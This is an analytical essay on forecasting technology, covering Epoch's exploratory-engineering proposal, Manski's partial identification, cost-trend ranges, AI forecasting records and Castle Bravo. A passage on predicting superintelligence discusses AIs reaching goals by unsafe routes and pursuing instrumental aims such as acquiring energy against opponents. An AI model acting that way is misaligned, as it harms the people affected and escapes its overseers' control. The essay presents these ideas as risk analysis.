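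Epoch proposed in July 2026 that some researchers should use this argument to study particular technologies. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but complains that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the spacecraft would be.

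In Epoch's procedure, researchers first specify a concrete technology, such as probes that land in another star system, copy themselves from local materials and launch the copies onward. They then state their assumptions about the AIs that would develop it, including how many there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. Finally, they estimate how long the AIs would take or what resources they would need.

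Epoch uses a dominance argument to answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. Suppose researchers could show that a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years. A billion much smarter AIs could surely do so too. The argument works in only one direction, because smarter AIs might still succeed if the human-level ones would fail. Epoch thinks that showing the human-level AIs would fail would at least focus the debate on which further abilities the smarter ones would need.

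The comparison also requires the more capable AIs to be at least as good at every task in the project. An AI that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at running a chemistry laboratory would not qualify. The more capable AIs also need the same numbers, speed and equipment. If each one needed a thousand times as much computing power, a company might be able to run only a million of them instead of a billion, and a million geniuses might not achieve what a billion experts could.

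It's also hard to show what the human-level AIs could do. In an invented example, a project would take human researchers 20 years: 12 years of thinking and 8 years of experiments that must be done in sequence and can't be sped up. AIs that think a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about six weeks, but the project would still take just over 8 years. By dominance, smarter AIs with the same equipment would need no longer than that. They might need much less, because they might choose better experiments or skip some of them. The calculation therefore gives only an upper bound on how long smarter AIs would take.

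Another objection is that people have already done this work, but Epoch answers that most of it addresses other questions. Economists estimate how AI would affect gross domestic product, but even a hundredfold rise in output would not show whether people had spread to the stars. Others point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that some physical things can grow that fast but is weak evidence about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg came closer. They used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for dismantling planets to argue that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe, but they made no explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch could think of only one public analysis that makes such assumptions, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could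 double in size on a scale of weeks.

Epoch's answer to the objection that the future is too uncertain for any of this is less convincing. It says that its proposal is in some ways easier than ordinary forecasting, because it aims more to show a plausible route to a technology than to say exactly when the technology will exist. But the third step of the procedure is to estimate how long the AIs would take, which is a forecast of a duration even if nobody knows the starting date. The rocket is poor evidence that exploratory engineering can supply such a forecast, because Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out from his equation whether to expect a rocket in space after 10 years or 100.

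### Partial identification

Once people are using a technology, forecasters have data about it, though seldom about every case. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes what economists call partial identification, a way to find out exactly how much such data can establish.

Suppose that companies have deployed a new system 1,000 times. Investigators observed 700 of the deployments and found that 70 did harm. They know nothing about the other 300. If none of the 300 did harm, the total is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. If all of them did, the total is 370, or 37%. The true share of harmful deployments is therefore between 7% and 37%, provided that the investigators classified the observed cases correctly.

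The width of the range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of missing cases. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow it. If investigators looked at 100,000 deployments and still could not observe 30% of them, the range would be just as wide. They have to find out about the missing cases or make an assumption about them:

| Assumption about the 300 unseen cases | Harmful cases among them | Harmful share of all 1,000 |
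|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 300 | 7% to 37% |
| At least as harmful as the seen cases, perhaps because owners hide accidents | 30 to 300 | 10% to 37% |
| Between half and twice as harmful as the seen cases | 15 to 60 | 8.5% to 13% |
| Exactly as harmful as the seen cases | 30 | 10% |

Many researchers would report 10%, the rate among the cases they had seen. That figure assumes the other cases are "missing at random", meaning that whether a case is missing has nothing to do with its outcome. Manski says this is rarely credible unless researchers have run an ideal randomised experiment. His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. In the table, each step towards a single figure requires an assumption about deployments that nobody has examined.

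The data can't show which assumption is right, because they contain nothing about the unseen cases. Manski (2011) points out in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* that an analyst can hold on to such an assumption forever by insisting that it stands until somebody disproves it. An advantage of reporting the wide range is that people who disagree about the unseen cases can all accept it.

Some useful assumptions are fairly easy to defend. One is that an outcome is equally likely in several groups. In Manski's example, three doctors' separate records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest but adds nothing to the result. An investigator could combine records from several countries in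 the same way if the system was equally dangerous in each. The data would refute this assumption if the ranges did not all overlap.

The main complaint about partial identification is that the ranges are too wide. The statistician William Cochran, who helped suggest a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, later decided that the values it gave were too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept that they can't draw conclusions as strong as they would like. How useful a wide range is depends on the question. A range of 7% to 37% is enough to refute a manufacturer's claim that fewer than 5% of deployments do harm, but not to decide whether more than 20% do.

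A worse problem for powerful technologies is that the average amount of damage has no fixed maximum. The method can give a range for the share of harmful cases because a share must be between 0% and 100%. But even if the 700 observed deployments caused average losses of $1,000, a single disaster among the other 300 could cost billions, so putting an upper bound on average damage requires an assumption about the worst possible case. The range also covers only the 1,000 deployments that have already happened. Applying it to next year's deployments requires another assumption, because the system may be more capable and its users different.

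### Goal-directed skill

If you play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, you can predict that it will win even though you can't predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for, but harder to predict exactly what it will do.

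The result of a chess game follows from its moves, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules have more consequences than any player can work out, and that a better player knows more of them. When Stockfish gives up a rook for no visible reason, a sensible opponent concludes that the sacrifice probably works in some way he can't see.

Chess ratings can quantify this confidence. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The best programs are thought to have a lead of roughly 800 points over the best humans, which gives an expected score of about 0.99. This prediction requires no chess analysis, but it relies on the results of many earlier games, and nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent AIs pursuing goals in the world.

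Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

The proof is compatible with predicting some of the decisions. If Stockfish can checkmate in one move and there is only one way to do it, a beginner can predict that move. Somebody with an identical copy of the program, running on the same settings, might predict every move without understanding any of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that developers of game-playing programs could predict that their systems would try to win.

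Yampolskiy differs from Yudkowsky and Soares in emphasizing how an AI reaches its goal. He argues that any desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. A chess program's moves harm nobody, so its opponent needs to predict only the result. But if an AI were told to cure a disease, people would care a great deal about how it ran its experiments. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

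The chess analogy also depends on knowing the goal. Programmers built Stockfish to win, and the rules of chess define winning. If nobody knows an AI's goal, the prediction that it will succeed is compatible with almost any result. Yampolskiy reports one partial remedy, instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring energy. A forecaster could use it to predict something about the AI's methods, but little about what the AI would finally do with them.

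Stockfish also starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent, under rules that neither player can change. Without its queen, it would probably lose to a grandmaster who had plenty of time to think. Outside chess, the two sides may start with unequal resources, and the rules are less fixed. A more intelligent agent might find options that its opponents did not know existed, or it might lack the money, machines or information to carry out any plan that would work.

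Finally, small accidents with large effects can limit what skill achieves, as in Heninger's pinball game. Suppose that accidents decide 40% of contests and favour each side equally often. Even a player who wins all the rest will win only 80% overall. But a skilled player may be able to avoid such contests, or to play many rounds so that a small advantage adds up. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds. The Stockfish argument is therefore strongest for an agent with a known goal, enough resources and many chances to recover from bad luck, and weakest for a single attempt at something that depends on events no one can control.

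### From capability to social consequences

We can know the limits of what a technology can do without knowing the limits of its effects on society. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees with Drexler that physical law allows very advanced nanotechnology, and that its factories would probably waste less and need shorter supply chains. But he points out that we can infer little from this about how fast the technology will arrive. Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with a few more centuries of progress at the present rate, or with millennia of much slower progress.

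Hanson guessed in 2013 that engineers had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a constant rate, his figures give about 60 to 240 more years. A reader replied that his estimate made sense only if human minds did the work, and that advanced AI could speed it up considerably.

The timing of a technology's arrival affects its social consequences. Drexler worried that a country with a small lead in nanotechnology might suddenly gain a large military advantage. Hanson objects that Drexler gives no argument for expecting nanotechnology to arrive suddenly. Modern jets can circle the world quickly, he says, but that hardly implied that the first nation with any industry could conquer it. Physics can't settle their other disagreement, which is about abundance. Drexler expected that countries with abundant goods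 would have little reason to compete for resources. Hanson replies that most economists long ago gave up the idea that people stop wanting more once they have "enough".

Forecasters can learn more about society from upper bounds than from lower bounds. If nobody can build a nuclear power unit light enough for a car, families will not drive nuclear cars, and Langer's predictions about them will fail whatever people want. Cheap travel might still arrive in some other way. A proof that a device is possible only adds to the list of things that might happen. Clarke could show in 1945 that satellites would be able to carry telephone calls between continents, but he could not show that glass fibres on the seabed would one day carry most of them more cheaply.

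## How ranges compare with point forecasts

A company planning a telephone network around Clarke's satellites would have wanted to know what a call would cost in twenty years. A forecaster can answer such a question with one value or a range, and anyone can check either answer once the date has passed. Checking a range takes more care, because a forecaster can avoid being wrong by making it so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

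### Scoring a range

The simplest test of ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For 90% intervals, it should be about nine in ten. But a forecaster can easily achieve that with uninformative ranges. Someone who answered nine questions with "between zero and infinity" and the tenth with an extremely narrow range would probably get exactly nine right.

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also takes account of width. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance of any miss. Lower scores are better. At 90%, α is 0.1, so every unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 points:

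| 90% interval | Score if the outcome is 18 | Score if the outcome is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 |
| 0 to 50 | 50 | 50 |

The factor 2/α means that a forecaster does best by reporting the interval she believes in. For a 90% interval, the factor is 20. Raising the top of the interval by one unit always adds 1 to her score, but it also subtracts 20 if the outcome is higher still. Since lower scores are better, the change is worth making as long as she thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than 5%. She should therefore stop when 5% of the probability lies above the interval. By the same reasoning, 5% should lie below it, which leaves 90% inside.

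An interval score would be unfair to a point forecast, because the forecaster never claimed a 90% chance of being exactly right. Statisticians can compare the two with the continuous ranked probability score, which takes the average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, and subtracts half the average distance between two random draws from the distribution. For a point forecast, this is the size of the error. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to 10 and 20, and another says 15. The first scores 2.5 whether the outcome is 15 or 20, while the second scores 0 if it is 15 and 5 if it is 20. Expressing uncertainty therefore leads to a better score only if the outcomes really are that uncertain.

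### Ranges from past costs

Forecasters have long records of what technologies cost, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used them to test how well a simple trend predicts both future costs and its own errors. They model the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random surprise with standard deviation K. The errors of a forecast then grow as follows:

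1. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, and extends it τ years into the future.
2. New surprises accumulate over those τ years. If they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ.
3. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. Averaging m past surprises leaves it with a variance of K²/m.
4. The forecast repeats that mistake every year for τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.
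5. The total error variance is K²(τ + τ²/m).

Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same m changes, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With ten past changes, this raises the error by a further 29% at every horizon.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical product that costs $100 today. Its cost has fallen by about 10% a year over the last ten years, with yearly surprises of about 10%.

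| Years ahead | τ + τ²/10 | Share of variance due to the uncertain trend | 90% interval for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9% | $75 to $110 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 33% | $37 to $100 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | $16 to $84 |
| 20 | 60 | 67% | $3 to $56 |

Going from 5 to 20 years ahead multiplies the variance by eight and the width of the range by √8, or about 2.8. The width is on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom rather than the difference in dollars. That ratio rises from 2.7 at 5 years to about 17 at 20 years.

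Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from various dates in the past. They used only the five yearly changes before each date, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Ranges based on independent surprises would therefore have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

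They explained the difference by allowing part of each year's surprise to carry over into the next. A carry-over of 0.63 reproduced the errors well across all 20 horizons. But they chose that value to match those same errors, and averaging separate estimates for the individual technologies gave only 0.25. The growth of the errors is therefore stronger evidence for their method than their size, which they partly fitted afterwards.

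Another limitation is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over their full records. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States had roughly doubled or tripled. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude it. The test shows how well trends predict the costs of technologies that do get cheaper, but not how to tell in advance which ones will.

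A cost range can still answer questions that a point forecast can't. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar panels up to 2013, when a watt of capacity cost 82 cents. For 2030, their formula gives a median of about 15 cents, in 2013 dollars, and a 90% interval from about 3 cents to 82 cents. The formula therefore gives roughly a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

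One example compares solar panels with an imagined rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. The point forecast, which extends solar's trend and holds the rival's cost constant, is that solar becomes cheaper after 11 years. If the rival's cost fluctuates as much as solar's, a forecast that accounts for those fluctuations gives solar a 19% chance of being cheaper after only 5 years and a 29% chance of still being more expensive after 20.

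The costs of fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict. On average, each extra percentage point of yearly improvement came with about three-quarters of a point more random yearly variation. The price of milk fell by about 2% a year and hardly strayed from that trend. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year, but the yearly change varied enormously. Forecast ranges therefore tend to be widest for the technologies that are changing fastest.

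Cost trends can be based on total production instead of calendar time. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that costs fall as a power of the total number of units produced. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws for predicting costs on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts, though a steady exponential fall over time did nearly as well. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) derived ranges from Wright's law and found that they worked reasonably well on 51 products and technologies. Wright's law and a trend over time often agree because total production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the cost fall exponentially too. They disagree when a government suddenly pays for many more units, because only Wright's law then predicts that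 costs will fall sooner.

A range from a single model leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing how to model learning. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Analysts can assume that every manufacturer in the world learns from every other, or that learning stays within one region or one type of machine. These models can give materially different costs, even with the same assumed learning rate.

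Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The institute has also extended the work from costs to how quickly people adopt a technology. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, give 90% ranges for electricity supply in 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year from solar and 4 to 17 from wind. (A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and the world now generates about 30 petawatt-hours a year.) Their middle estimate for solar is 85, and they conclude from it that even the most aggressive of the leading energy scenarios are too pessimistic. At the bottom of their range, though, solar would supply only about three-fifths as much electricity as the world generates today.

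### Ranges from experts

A new technology has no cost record to extend, so planners often have to ask experts for a range. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked how well this had worked for six energy technologies. They took ranges from expert surveys and produced comparable ranges with four models that used only the data available at the time. They then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

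The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about nine in ten should have contained the actual cost. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle values were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, in which CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, describes the study.

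The models were still wrong in the same direction as the experts. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts were higher than the actual cost in 2019. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy, markets and social pressure were changing the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies aren't six independent tests, because one shared cause could have pushed most of the costs below their forecasts. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts, since they could compare only a few technologies and some expert ranges did contain the result.

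They also made forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. Nobody can yet tell whether these ranges are too narrow, but retrospective reviews have often found ranges that were. To address this, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, suggest passing forecasts back and forth between technical experts and people who study public policy and the adoption of technology. Engineers know a device well but may pay too little attention to the rules, customers and politics that will shape its cost. The approach came out of a pilot study, but the researchers have yet to show that the resulting ranges contain the outcome more often.

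Another remedy is to ask experts about something they can judge better than costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much builders had to customise them, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for existing technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. But a wide range can overlap heavily with actual costs without being informative, so an interval score would be a better test.

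Experts can also learn to give wider ranges. Intelligence analysts gave overconfident intervals before a commercial training course and better calibrated ones afterwards. But on questions with two possible answers, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. They had apparently learned to be less confident in general, without getting better at recognising when they were likely to be wrong.

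### The record on AI

Many AI forecasts have also underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests for June 2022. Their median forecast was that AI would solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50.3%. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Four questions are too few to measure calibration, but well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about 5% of the time if the questions were independent.

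A larger comparison began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute put long-range questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier, mostly shorter-range questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought it unlikely, but the experts' probability was nearly four times as high as the superforecasters'. Skill at forecasting elections a few months ahead may not carry over to a field changing as quickly as AI.

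Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman systems within about three years. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later. In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something that happens 24 months into the scenario would take about 37 months. They could measure the pace because the scenario gave specific figures for particular dates. If they had published only a wide range of possible years, nobody could have learned much from it after nine months.

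The dates people give for human-level AI also depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the surveyors asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the corresponding date was 2116. The two conditions are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording. In a survey one year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060. A researcher's 90% interval for one of these questions could be much narrower than the gap between the two combined forecasts. Sarma and colleagues have good grounds for rating predictions of specific dates as a weak signal in their review.

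Even the present abilities of AI systems are uncertain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. The upper end is about eleven times the lower one, which amounts to 14 to 24 months of progress if task lengths double every four to seven months. A forecaster who extends the trend from the middle figure alone therefore starts with a large margin of error that the forecast does not show.

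### Why institutions ask for one number

In a possibly apocryphal story, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Charles Manski calls the habit of reporting unjustifiably exact results "incredible certitude". His work on partial identification treats a range as the honest result of incomplete data.

His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws will cost the United States government. In March 2010 the CBO told Congress that two linked bills, mostly about health care, would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. That figure was a small difference between very large costs and savings. Extending insurance coverage would cost about $940 billion, so if that part alone cost 15% more than expected, the bills would no longer reduce the deficit.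 The estimate required predictions about how employers, patients, doctors and insurers would respond to new rules, but newspapers and politicians repeated the single figure.

Congress has practical reasons for wanting a point forecast of what a bill will cost. Its budget rules can depend on whether a bill raises the deficit, and a range from a $100 billion saving to a $50 billion cost wouldn't settle that question. Supporters would quote one end and opponents the other. With a single figure from a neutral source, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the two sides at least argue about the same number. The CBO also applies the same methods to every bill, so Congress can compare bills even if all the estimates are uncertain. The CBO could still show its uncertainty by publishing a range and naming the value that Congress should use for its rules. It already gives ranges for some of its economic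 projections.

Researchers have their own incentives to sound certain. A firm result is easier to publish and attracts more attention, and a client may think an adviser who gives a wide range doesn't know the subject. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) considers several defences of claiming unwarranted certainty and concludes that it has at most some appeal in limited contexts and should not be general practice.

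Preferring a precise estimate can be reasonable. In an experiment by the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, people learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and chose between two earlier estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. About nine in ten preferred the narrow one, although it was wrong. Treated as 90% intervals, the narrow estimate would have an interval score of 190 and the wide one 250. Lower is better, so the majority chose the estimate with the better score. If the true number had been 170, the narrow estimate would have scored 410, and the wide one would have been better.

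### The case for point forecasts

One outcome shows how large a point forecast's error was, but it reveals little about whether a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Even ten outcomes are not enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones reliably. A forecaster whose intervals do contain the outcome 90% of the time still has about a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten. One whose intervals contain it only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right and appearing well calibrated. Nobody can collect ten outcomes for a technology that arrives only once, such as the first human-level AI.

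Checking forecasts can expose poor forecasters. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looks back at 40 technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. The article suggests that the magazine did badly partly because nobody had held it to account, and cites other research finding that accountability improves forecasts. Sales are a harsh test of a breakthrough, and some of the technologies may need longer. But the test was possible only because the magazine had named particular technologies.

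Point forecasts are also easy to combine. If three people predict costs of 10, 14 and 24, their average is 16, and the error of that average can never be greater than the average of their three errors. If their errors are independent, it will often be much smaller. Intervals are harder to combine. Suppose one expert says 10 to 20 and another says 40 to 50. Averaging the ends gives 25 to 35, which neither believes. An interval from 10 to 50 covers both views but also includes the values between 20 and 40, which both experts consider unlikely. If the experts provide full distributions, an analyst can average the probabilities and keep both peaks, but each expert has to provide more than two numbers.

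Even when people must act on a single number, they may need a range to choose it. A utility has to decide how much generating capacity to build, and the best amount is often not the best point forecast of demand. Suppose every gigawatt of missing capacity would cost a country nine times as much as a gigawatt that stood idle. Adding one more gigawatt is then worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 10%, so the utility should build enough to have a 90% chance of meeting demand. It can't work out that amount from the median forecast alone, and building to the median would leave the country short of power about half the time.

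## When the outcome falls outside the range

A planner who prepares for nearly every outcome in a range can still be unprepared if the range is wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, they expected a yield of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT) and estimated a range of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

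### Castle Bravo

Bravo was the first American hydrogen bomb with a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which combines lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Up to 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But fusion of tritium with deuterium releases very fast neutrons, which can also break up lithium-7 and produce tritium. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the neutrons from that fusion split more of the uranium around the fuel. Uranium fission supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

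Published accounts differ on the predicted yield of the Castle Bravo test. A short history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives 6 to 7 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives 5 to 6, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of a later dispute about particle colliders, gives 5. Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013) calls 6 megatons the most anyone predicted.

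Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) is the most first-hand account, drawing on telegrams and memos from the time. It confirms that the yield was much larger than the best estimate, but not that it was a total surprise. The scientists running the test had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield that safety planners should allow for, even though it was not expected. The figure the designers radioed on 18 February was high enough to cover the actual 15 megatons. The organisers' policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told aircrews to keep a distance based on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

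Fallout did most of the harm. Within five hours, potentially lethal amounts were reaching the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Fallout also reached 28 Americans at a weather station and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The high yield made the fallout worse, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited islands would have received fallout even at the expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on yield. They also reject the official explanation at the time, that the wind had shifted. The forecast direction of the important upper winds was off by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error.

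In their view, the planners' main mistake was about where the debris would go. After Mike, a 10.4-megaton hydrogen bomb test in 1952, monitors could account for only about 5% of the debris. Many people concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere and would come down slowly, after losing most of its radioactivity. So the planners assumed that Bravo's dangerous debris would start in a column 15 miles wide that ended where the stratosphere began. Instead, large particles fell quickly from a stratospheric cloud about 100 miles wide.

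The planners had added three safety margins. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than usual, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. The smaller particles alone doubled the zone's area. But all three applied only to debris from the narrow column, not to heavy fallout from the stratosphere.

Mike's missing debris was an example of the problem Manski describes, in which people fill in unseen cases with an assumption. Wellerstein points out that Mike's fallout blew over the open sea, while the monitors seem to have been only on islands. The monitors would have measured little whether the debris was in the stratosphere or in the ocean.

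The later tests in the Castle series show how the designers changed their ranges after Bravo. These are the Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures, in megatons:

| Test | Range before Bravo | Range after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4 to 8 | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5 to 7 | 1.5 to 15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33 to 2.5 | 0.33 to 4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1 to 6 | 1 to 18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 7.5 to 15 | 13.5 |
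| Nectar | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 5 | 1.69 |

Only one of the five original ranges contained the result, but four of the five later ones did. Nobody seems to have attached probabilities to these ranges, so they can't be scored for calibration, but the original ones were clearly too narrow, as experts' cost ranges often are. Lithium-7 explains only some of the misses. Romeo's lithium was more than 90% lithium-7, but Union's was only 5%, and Union still exceeded its original range. Koon failed because neutrons from its first stage heated the fuel too early. The designers had raised the top of Koon's range in response to Bravo without changing the bottom.

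### The bound on igniting the atmosphere

Some physicists on the wartime bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to continue, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. They had ruled this out before the first bomb test in July 1945, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in LA-602, a 1946 report for what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their written version may not match the wartime reasoning in every detail.

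Their argument compares two rates:

1. Fusion in hot air releases energy, mostly as fast-moving particles, which heat the air around them.
2. Electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes.
3. The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it.
4. At every temperature they considered, the losses were greater than the gains.

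Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched, which gave each nucleus an effective target area of 2 barns. (Physicists measure the likelihood of a nuclear reaction in barns.) In experiments where neutrons hit nitrogen, the peak values had been only about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for the reactions they considered, and that all this energy stayed where it was released.

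"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" found that the safety margin became disquietingly small as the air got hotter. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to the most dangerous temperatures. With a much larger bomb, the electrons would lose still more energy through collisions with light, which would stop the reaction after it had spread a short distance. The paper still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

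Later work supported them. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a nuclear explosion could spread through the oceans only if the water had about twenty times its actual share of deuterium and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons.

### Why one argument was sounder

Both arguments depended on how readily a light nucleus would react. For nitrogen, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed a value far above anything they expected. Bravo's designers treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, which was close to the lowest possible value. That assumption might have been reasonable for a best guess but was wrong for an upper limit, because any error could only make the yield larger.

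The two groups also had different tasks. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so they could exaggerate the gains and still reach their conclusion. Bravo's designers wanted a realistic estimate of the yield, which they couldn't have got by exaggerating every reaction. They needed one calculation for the likely yield and another for the maximum. The telegram of 18 February suggests that they eventually made both.

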